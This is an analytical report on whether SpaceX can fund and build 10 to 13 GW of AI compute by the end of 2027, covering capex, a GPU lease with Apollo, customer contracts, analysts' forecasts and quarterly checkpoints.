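SpaceX's accounts suggest a cost per gigawatt in the upper half of the table. The company spent $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. In the third, its total capital expenditure (capex) was $19.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). If AI's share of capex stayed at 86%, AI spending over the six months came to about $32.7 billion. Nameplate compute grew by 0.7 GW over the same period, which works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt. The true cost per gigawatt was probably lower, because some of the money went into turbines and buildings that will come into use later.

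Including the fourth quarter reduces this distortion. SpaceX expects to spend $35 to $40 billion in that quarter. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* links the increase to the rising cost of AI infrastructure. On the same assumption about AI's share, the nine months to December would cost $63 to $67 billion and add 1.5 to 2 GW, or $31 to $45 billion per gigawatt. Cape Fear's lowest figure looks too low, unless much of the equipment is leased and so missing from the capex total. A range of $300 to $450 billion for 10 GW seems reasonable.

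SpaceX has never spent at that rate. Its 2026 capex will be $83 to $88 billion if the fourth quarter goes as planned. Even at a total cost of $300 billion, SpaceX would have to spend $75 billion a quarter in 2027, about twice its fourth-quarter plan. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that their own cost range for the August target, $300 to $500 billion, would put SpaceX's spending level with that of Amazon's cloud business and Google, which earn far more.

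The August call showed that investors' tolerance for spending has limits. Second-quarter capex was $18.4 billion, when analysts had expected $13.2 billion, and the shares fell 6% to 8% in after-hours trading. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Fortune (2026) that the cause was AI spending "more than double what was expected". SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said on the call that capex in the next two quarters would be similar to the second quarter's. The October plan put fourth-quarter capex at about twice that level.

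### Where the money could come from

SpaceX had $100 billion of cash and securities at the end of June, most of it from the $85.7 billion raised in its stock market listing. In the third quarter it made a profit of $4.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Posts $4.4 Billion Profit as Capital Spending Exceeds Revenue* (2026), but its capital spending exceeded revenue by $5 billion. If operations bring in $15 billion of cash over the second half of the year, SpaceX will start 2027 with $55 to $60 billion before any new borrowing.

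Rent from customers could supply a lot more. Johnsen forecast in August that revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by December 2026. If SpaceX adds 10 GW evenly through 2027, an average of 5 GW of the new compute would be running during the year. Renting out half of that at $40 billion per gigawatt a year would bring in $100 billion, on top of the $100 billion from existing revenue if it stays at the December rate. After operating costs of perhaps a third, about $130 billion of the $200 billion would be left to invest.

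With its savings and the $44 billion from its largest chip lease, SpaceX would then have around $230 billion. That would cover Cape Fear's lowest estimate but fall $70 to $220 billion short of the more likely range. The shortfall would be larger if most of the compute arrived late in the year, because customers start paying only when the chips run.

SpaceX could sell more shares or bonds. Its first bond sale raised $25 billion. Johnsen has said the company wants to keep its investment-grade credit rating, which limits how much it can borrow against its current profits. Much of the extra money will therefore probably come from loans secured on the chips.

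### How the chip lease works

On 25 October Musk announced $40 billion of debt for GPUs arriving in 2027. The investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs led the deal, which covers Vera Rubin systems, according to *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026). SpaceX had financed chips through a lease earlier. Its debt rose from $14 billion to about $23 billion in 2025, and *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* (Pau and Weinberg) ties much of the increase to a lease with the investment firm Valor Equity Partners.

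SpaceX signed the lease on 1 December. A company managed by an Apollo affiliate will buy up to $51.3 billion of GPUs and related equipment in batches and rent them to SpaceX for about five years each. SpaceX pays 15% of each batch before the purchase, or $7.7 billion in all. Investors finance the other $43.6 billion, and SpaceX repays one-nineteenth of that each quarter, plus interest at about 8.28%. At the end of the lease, SpaceX can buy the equipment for a nominal sum, so the deal is closer to buying on installments than to renting.

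Second Order by TKN estimates that the rent will be close to $3.2 billion a quarter when every batch is running, with $2.3 billion going to principal and $0.9 billion to interest. The interest shrinks as SpaceX repays the loan. Over the whole term SpaceX would pay about $60 billion for equipment priced at $51.3 billion.

The terms became tougher for SpaceX between October and December. The October version required no advance payment, and SpaceX would have repaid a twentieth each quarter instead of a nineteenth. Bloomberg reported on 23 October that turmoil in credit markets had reopened talks on pricing, according to EconoTimes. Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) reports that investors still wanted more notes than were on offer, so Apollo and Goldman increased the sale to about $44 billion. Lenders charged 2.4 percentage points more than SpaceX pays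 on its ordinary bonds.

The extra interest reflects doubt about the collateral. If SpaceX stopped paying, the lenders would own hundreds of thousands of used GPUs, and selling that many at once would push down the price. *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the credit rating agency KBRA has flagged the GPUs' uncertain value in a forced sale. SpaceX also can't easily get out of the lease if chips become cheaper. To end the signed lease early, it would have to pay the remaining balance plus a make-whole payment, which compensates lenders for interest they would have earned, although Musk described the debt as mostly callable, meaning that SpaceX can repay it early, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt to buy* (Stanciuc, 2026).

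At $28 to $35 billion of equipment per gigawatt, the lease pays for 1.5 to 1.8 GW. The training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin processors that Musk wants by the end of June would draw slightly less, at 1.2 to 1.4 GW. The lease's timing also matches the cluster's, though SpaceX hasn't said which data centers will get the leased chips. SpaceX would need about six deals of this size to finance 10 GW, and this one is already the largest GPU financing on record.

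Musk says that debt markets have shut out most AI companies, and that SpaceX can still borrow because of its satellite internet and launch businesses (Sinkewicz, 2026, *SpaceX secures $40B in financing for GPUs*). If he is right, weaker rivals will struggle to bid for the same chips, but SpaceX will also have to raise record sums from lenders who are becoming more cautious.

### Help from suppliers

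Nvidia could fill part of the gap. A supplier can let a customer pay over time, invest in the customer, or promise lenders that it will cover missed payments. Lenders charge less with such a promise because they can rely on the supplier's credit as well as the customer's. In the summer of 2026, for example, the chip company Broadcom backed a $36 billion deal to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Miller.

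Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Nvidia to support SpaceX in one of these ways. The published terms of the Apollo lease include no Nvidia guarantee, and SpaceX's 8.28% rate suggests that lenders are relying mainly on SpaceX and the chips for repayment. Nvidia could still offer better payment terms on the rest of the order. That would be a large risk, because if demand for computing fell, Nvidia would lose both a customer and the money it had lent.

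### Customers who can leave in 90 days

Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 until May 2029, and Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month until June 2029, according to Bavto. The contracts are worth about $75 billion over their full terms. But the customers can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, so SpaceX can be sure of only about three months' payments at any time, or $6.5 billion in total, while its chip lease commits it for about five years.

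The 90-day notice period helps SpaceX sell because customers don't have to treat the contract as long-term debt, so their finance departments can approve a high price more easily. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that Microsoft could rent 3 GW on these terms for $50 billion per gigawatt a year.

Customers are unlikely to leave while computing is scarce, and SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else if they did. But if prices fell, they would all want to leave at the same time. A customer could also threaten to cancel to negotiate a lower rent. Lenders will notice these risks, so future chip loans will be harder to get on the strength of customer contracts alone.

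### Does a gigawatt pay for itself in a year?

SpaceX's claim of a payback in under a year could be true at the prices in its existing contracts. Google's contract works out to $11.46 per GPU per hour, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use $3 as a conservative market rate. Nishball and colleagues estimate that owning and running a B300 costs $2.37 an hour. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, Google is paying about $50 billion a year per gigawatt. Anthropic pays a similar amount per gigawatt for the older chips at Colossus 1.

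The table divides three of the cost estimates by three levels of rent. It leaves out electricity, staff and interest, so real payback would take longer.

| Cost per GW | At $50 billion a year | At $30 billion a year | At $12 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22.5 billion | 5 months | 9 months | 23 months |
| $34.5 billion | 8 months | 14 months | 35 months |
| $50 billion | 12 months | 20 months | 50 months |

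The last column is the rent at $3 an hour. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that annual rent of $30 to $50 billion would repay the investment in under a year, but at their own cost estimate of $50 billion, repayment would take 12 to 20 months. Their claim holds only if SpaceX builds for less than they assume or if they are counting only the cost of the chips, a possibility Bavto raised. A difference of a few months affects how much of 2027's construction SpaceX can fund with rent from the first half of the year.

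Today's rents may not last either. SpaceX charges a premium because it can deliver large amounts of computing within months, and few others can. Adding 10 GW would make computing less scarce, just as the capacity Microsoft ordered in 2026 starts to open. However, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of GB300s by selling access to their models. If that is roughly right, they can afford SpaceX's prices and will keep paying them as long as they can't find enough computing elsewhere.

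If rents fell to $12 billion per gigawatt, SpaceX would probably not default on the Apollo lease. First-year payments are about $12.5 billion, or $7 to $8.5 billion per gigawatt, which would leave $3.5 to $5 billion per gigawatt for power, buildings and staff. But SpaceX would have little left to buy more chips, and lenders would want better terms before financing the next batch. If rents fell in the first half of 2027, SpaceX could run out of money for GPUs well before it reached 10 GW.

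## Why analysts called the target achievable

Despite the shortages of turbines, chips and money, the research firm SemiAnalysis has written twice that SpaceX can build about as fast as Musk promises. News sites then repeated this conclusion as the view of "analysts", but no other published forecast for the end of 2027 matches it. Morgan Stanley, which recommends SpaceX's shares, expects only about 8 GW.

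### SemiAnalysis's case

In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues concluded that SpaceX was "on track to build about 10GW by year-end 2027". They reasoned that because SpaceX had put up MiniHard in about five months, it had time to put up many more such buildings before the end of 2027. They had also looked for sites around the country that would suit the company, and had a list of the gas-fired equipment that more than 30 suppliers could deliver each quarter. They expected high rents and help from Nvidia to pay for the chips.

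The 10 GW in that sentence is a total. Another passage in the same report is about building more than 10 GW in 2027 alone, which would bring the total to over 12 GW. So even the original source uses 10 GW for both the total and the capacity added in 2027.

In November, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 GW under construction at old and new sites. They had identified more than 9 GW of capacity in all, and more than 8 GW of power under Musk's management. They called 13 GW "possible" but gave no probability. They also wrote that by reaching 13 GW, SpaceX would match in a year and a half all the data center capacity Google built from 1999 to 2026. If that period starts in mid-2026, when SpaceX had 1.4 GW, the company would be adding 11.6 GW, not 13.

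### Where the numbers come from

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, the sales page for its database, describes how the firm tracks more than 5,000 data centers. Property records and permits show who is assembling land. Satellite images show grading, foundations and steel, and later the size of the cooling plant. Utility filings and public records requests help show when power arrives. The firm also compares the sites with its estimates of chip shipments.

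In its work on SpaceX, it also used a recording of a county meeting and talk among suppliers. On 23 June, six weeks before Musk gave his first target, it told clients that an order for 5 to 10 GW in 2027 was circulating in the supply chain.

Satellite images can be a good way to count equipment. In mid-May 2026, Cleanview used them to count 59 turbines at Southaven, when the state had confirmed 46. The state's count for June was 60, so Cleanview's was probably right.

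Counting capacity under construction is harder because companies define "construction" differently. Sightline Climate, another tracking firm, estimated that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due to open in the US in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than that under construction. Because the two trackers disagree this much about the whole country, one firm's figure of 3.6 GW for SpaceX needs a second source.

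Outsiders can't easily check SemiAnalysis's estimates. The public parts of its two SpaceX reports give totals and a few pictures. The paid part of the August report discusses sites that SemiAnalysis "suspects" Musk might take, and the paid part of the November report covers likely power supplies, another possible site and the prices of future contracts. The site-by-site data is in a database that SemiAnalysis sells separately from its newsletter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts this approach with that of Epoch AI, which publishes its method.

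SemiAnalysis sells the database to investors, cloud companies, and makers of chips and equipment. It advertises the database repeatedly in both SpaceX reports, and a striking forecast helps attract buyers. But investors who lose money on a bad forecast may not renew, so the firm also has a reason to be accurate. The database compares the megawatts each company promised with what it delivered every quarter. Those comparisons would be some of the best evidence on whether Musk's target is achievable, but only clients can see them.

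### Does "identified" mean owned, permitted or suspected?

The 9 GW probably includes both sites under construction and sites that were only inferred or suspected. SpaceX owns the Gun Range plot and its Starbase campus, and was building at both. The data center at Terafab is inferred from the county meeting, and in August some of the sites were only suspected. SemiAnalysis has not published how much of the 9 GW has permits.

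The 3.6 GW under construction is the most certain part of the expansion. SpaceX had about 2.1 GW running at the end of October. If none of that is included in the 3.6 GW, finishing everything under construction would bring the total to 5.7 GW, or 44% of the 13 GW target. The remaining 7.3 GW would have to come from buildings that SpaceX had not started by early November, which would take 15 buildings at 500 MW each.

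How much of the 13 GW lacks a known site depends on whether the 9 GW includes data centers that are already running. ServerNews describes the 9 GW as the capacity of all the tracked sites, including both Colossus complexes, which would leave up to 4 GW without a known site. If the 9 GW is all new, SpaceX would have about 11 GW and need sites for another 2 GW to reach 13 GW. Colossus 3 in Arizona could fill either gap on paper, unless SemiAnalysis has already counted it, but the county has not yet voted on it. SpaceX could also put larger buildings on land it already has or rent space from other developers.

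SemiAnalysis measures critical IT power, which is the power a building can supply to its computing equipment. A finished but empty hall therefore adds to SemiAnalysis's figure but not to SpaceX's nameplate compute. Even if every hall were full, 9 GW of IT power would support only about 7.9 GW of nameplate compute if SpaceX counts just the GPU servers.

The power shortfall is also larger than it seems. At a PUE of 1.2, 9 GW of computing equipment needs 10.8 GW of facility power, so 8 GW falls short by nearly 3 GW rather than 1 GW. For 13 GW of computing equipment, the shortfall is 7.6 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for companies other than the biggest cloud providers, unless better evidence is available for a site. At that PUE, the shortfall for 13 GW of computing equipment would be about 10 GW.

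Some of the 8 GW may also arrive too late. *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center* (Wang, July) lists 8.5 GW of turbines that SpaceX had installed or could expect: 2 GW installed, 4.5 GW in twelve large turbines from Doosan, and about 2 GW from APR Energy and a joint venture involving Caterpillar. That total is close to SemiAnalysis's figure, though the two may not cover the same turbines. Without the Doosan turbines, which are unlikely to be ready before the end of 2027, Wang's total falls to 4 GW.

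SpaceX's data centers may not get all of the 8 GW either, because the figure covers power under Musk's management and Terafab will need power to make chips. SemiAnalysis describes Terafab as a project of more than 10 GW.

Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute the gap to SpaceX's practice of starting buildings before it has chosen their power supply. This worked at Colossus 2, but it would have to work at many more sites in 2027.

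### SemiAnalysis's record on Colossus 2

Most of SemiAnalysis's forecasts for Colossus 2 have been right, and its largest timing error was to underestimate the pace of progress. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues made several forecasts that can now be checked.

The analysts expected the site to have more data center capacity for a single training cluster than Meta or Anthropic by the end of that month. The chillers were in place by then, but Epoch AI dates the first cluster to about 19 October, so the forecast was about right for cooling and up to three weeks early for a working site. They also expected xAI to be training large models there in early 2026, which seems to have happened, though with only 239 MW of IT power.

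The analysts also thought xAI would probably exceed the 1.1 GW of turbines that Solaris had planned for the second quarter of 2027 and reach more than 1.5 GW. SpaceX passed both figures by July 2026, mainly by finding other suppliers.

They also called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt data center. Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November put it second, at 946 MW, behind a 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic. The ranking used the June figure for Colossus 2, although Epoch AI counted the third building as running by late October. Epoch AI's estimates also fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so a 9% difference is too small to show which site passed a gigawatt first.

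SemiAnalysis's forecast that xAI would probably expand in the Middle East, perhaps in Saudi Arabia, has not come true so far. The company's known new sites are all in the United States.

SemiAnalysis's August 2026 forecast of 2 GW by the end of the year was probably met two months early. This record is a good reason to trust the firm's account of buildings already under construction. It is weaker support for the 2027 total, which depends mostly on buildings that SpaceX hasn't started and that satellites therefore can't photograph. The Saudi forecast also shows how uncertain the firm's guesses about future sites can be.

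### How one analysis became "analysts"

The first retelling appeared in August, when 卜 reported in *微软缺算力，马斯克补上？*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that SpaceX was on course to add more than 10 GW by the end of 2027. That figure was the expected total, not an addition. Later that month, Wang (2026) wrote in *Semianalysis Shows SpaceX Has Everything for 10 GW 2027 AI Data Center* that SpaceX had the sites and only had to execute its plan, but SemiAnalysis had written that SpaceX would need to search the whole country for land.

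Two days after the November report came out, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* stated in its headline that analysts called the target realistic. The article itself was more careful, describing the plan as doable "if the stars align". It also wrongly named the source as Semiaccurate, an unrelated chip news site.

ServerNews summarized that article the same day. It repeated the wrong name, although its link led to SemiAnalysis, and changed "more than 9 GW" to "up to 9 GW". On 26 November, *SpaceX Might Build More AI Compute In 18 Months Than Google* (Hawkins, 2026) gave the same figures and attributed them to unnamed "analysts". A reader of all these articles could easily think that several groups had studied the plan and agreed.

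Only SemiAnalysis has published a site-based case for 10 GW or more. Cape Fear Advisors has estimated the cost without forecasting how much SpaceX will build, and Epoch AI tracks individual sites rather than the company's total. No utility or engineering firm is publicly known to have assessed the 13 GW target.

### Lower forecasts

Two banks have published forecasts of their own.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected compute |
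|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan | July 2026 | About 9 GW by 2029, on the ground |
| Morgan Stanley | July 2026 | 8 GW in 2028, 16 GW by 2030 |
| SemiAnalysis | August 2026 | About 10 GW at the end of 2027 |
| SemiAnalysis | 3 November 2026 | 13 GW "possible" at the end of 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley | 10 November 2026 | Just over 8 GW at the end of 2027 |

J.P. Morgan's figure, reported by Sriram of Reuters, is out of date because it predates both of Musk's targets. Morgan Stanley has since updated its July forecast, which Wang reported. *摩根士丹利：SpaceX正度过新云高峰迈向机器人与太空基建 维持“增持”评级及目标价300美元* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the bank's newer note, reports that the bank now expects SpaceX to reach 8 GW by the end of 2027, earlier than it previously forecast. The bank moved closer to Musk's view partly because it was impressed by how quickly MiniHard was built.

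Under Morgan Stanley's 8 GW estimate, SpaceX would still add only 5 to 5.5 GW in 2027, about half of Musk's figure. The summary lists chips, power and financing as the main factors but doesn't show how the bank weighed them. The bank expects SpaceX to issue about $120 billion in 2027, presumably in shares and debt. In July it had expected SpaceX to need an average of $84 billion a year in outside funding from 2027 to 2034, according to Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026). The bank called SpaceX's ability to raise that money one of the greatest risks to its forecasts.

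The bank also expected capital spending to reach $300 billion a year by 2031. SpaceX would probably have to spend at least that much in 2027 to add 10 GW.

The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors objects to the cost, which it puts at a minimum of $225 billion for 2027. It counts another $430 billion of announced SpaceX projects that the company still has to fund. It also estimates that SpaceX's chip purchases in 2027 would equal 29 to 58% of Nvidia's current annual revenue, compared with 16% for Nvidia's largest direct customer now. These obstacles don't make the target impossible, but SpaceX needs both the money and the chips before it can rent out most of the new compute.

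SpaceX wants to add more capacity in 2027 alone than the five largest data centers tracked by Epoch AI will have when they are finished. Those five will have a combined 9.1 GW of IT power, and four of them are due in 2028.

### Musk's earlier deadlines

Musk has often announced computing capacity before it existed. On 17 January 2026, he posted that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW in April, as quoted in 3dtested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The table compares these and other claims with later evidence.

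| What Musk said | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The first 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 will start going online | A few weeks after July 2025 | The first 110,000 started around 19 October 2025; the total reached 550,000 by 25 September 2026 |
| Colossus 2 is a gigawatt cluster | January 2026 | 239 MW of IT power in January, 946 MW in mid-June |
| Colossus 2 reaches 1.5 GW | April 2026 | 490 MW in early April; about 1.5 GW in October |
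| SpaceX passes 2 GW in total | End of 2026 | Probably reached around the end of October |
| Gun Range opens | End of November 2026 | No clear public evidence by 5 December |

Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt between five and eight months after Musk said it had, and it reached 1.5 GW about six months late. The 2 GW target went much better. Musk set it less than five months before the deadline, when MiniHard was already up and hundreds of thousands of chips were on the way. The 2027 target is more like the earlier ones, because much of the work had not started when he announced it.

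If SpaceX plans to grow from 3 to 13 GW at an even pace during 2027, a six-month delay would leave it with about 8 GW at the end of the year, the amount planned for the end of June. The match with Morgan Stanley's forecast is a coincidence, but it shows that a delay like the one Colossus 2 has already had would be enough to produce the bank's number.

### Checkpoints for 2027

SpaceX's quarterly reports will show whether it is on schedule. The table assumes that the company ends 2026 with 3 GW, then starts 2027 at 0.4 GW a month and speeds up steadily to add 10 GW over the year. This schedule is lenient early on, because an even pace would require 2.5 GW every quarter.

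| End of quarter | Total energized (GW) | GPUs added since 1 January 2027 | Added turbine capacity with permission to run (GW) | A slip if SpaceX reports adding less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 3.0 | | | 0.8 GW in the quarter |
| March 2027 | 4.4 | 450,000 to 720,000 | 1.3 to 2.1 | 1.4 GW |
| June 2027 | 6.6 | 1.1 to 1.4 million | 3.4 to 5.2 | 2.1 GW |
| September 2027 | 9.4 | 2.0 to 2.5 million | 6.1 to 9.3 | 2.9 GW |
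| December 2027 | 13.0 | 3.1 to 3.8 million | 9.4 to 14.5 | 3.6 GW |

The GPU counts assume Vera Rubin systems, except that the high figure for March allows for GB300s. These GPUs would add to the 1.44 million that SpaceX planned to have by the end of 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). The lower turbine figures assume that the grid supplies the same share of power as at Colossus 2, and the higher ones assume no grid power. Both exclude turbines that only replace the temporary machines at Southaven.

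The December 2026 figure should be published in January or February. If SpaceX added less than 0.8 GW, it would fall below the low end of its own forecast and would have to add more than 10.5 GW in 2027 to reach 13 GW.

The March figure will be of little help in judging whether 13 GW or 8 GW is more likely. A company heading for 8 GW at an even pace would have about 4.2 GW by then, which is hard to distinguish from 4.4 GW because SpaceX rounds to the nearest tenth and new halls open in large blocks. First-quarter spending may be more useful. At $30 to $45 billion per gigawatt, adding 1.4 GW costs $43 to $65 billion, and SpaceX also has to pay early for buildings and equipment due later in the year. If spending that quarter, including leased chips, stays at the $35 to $40 billion planned for the end of 2026, SpaceX will probably miss the target.

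The two paths reach 6.6 GW and 5.5 GW by the end of June. SpaceX will probably publish its actual capacity for that date in late July or August, and the figure will be the first clear test of the 13 GW target. Musk's cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin processors is also due by the end of June. It would supply only about a third of the 3.6 GW that SpaceX needs to add in the first half, so opening it on time would not be enough.

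SpaceX needs turbine permits earlier than the table's dates suggest. State permit files should show applications for several gigawatts outside Southaven by the end of March, because a full federal review takes so long. If they don't, SpaceX must be relying on temporary turbines, smaller plants or the grid.

From September, nameplate compute needs an outside check, in case SpaceX has installed GPUs in halls that lack power. Satellite estimates can help, but given Epoch AI's margin of error, a building it estimates at 500 MW could easily have 360 to 700 MW. Satellite estimates would reveal a building that never opened, but probably not one running at three-quarters of its capacity.
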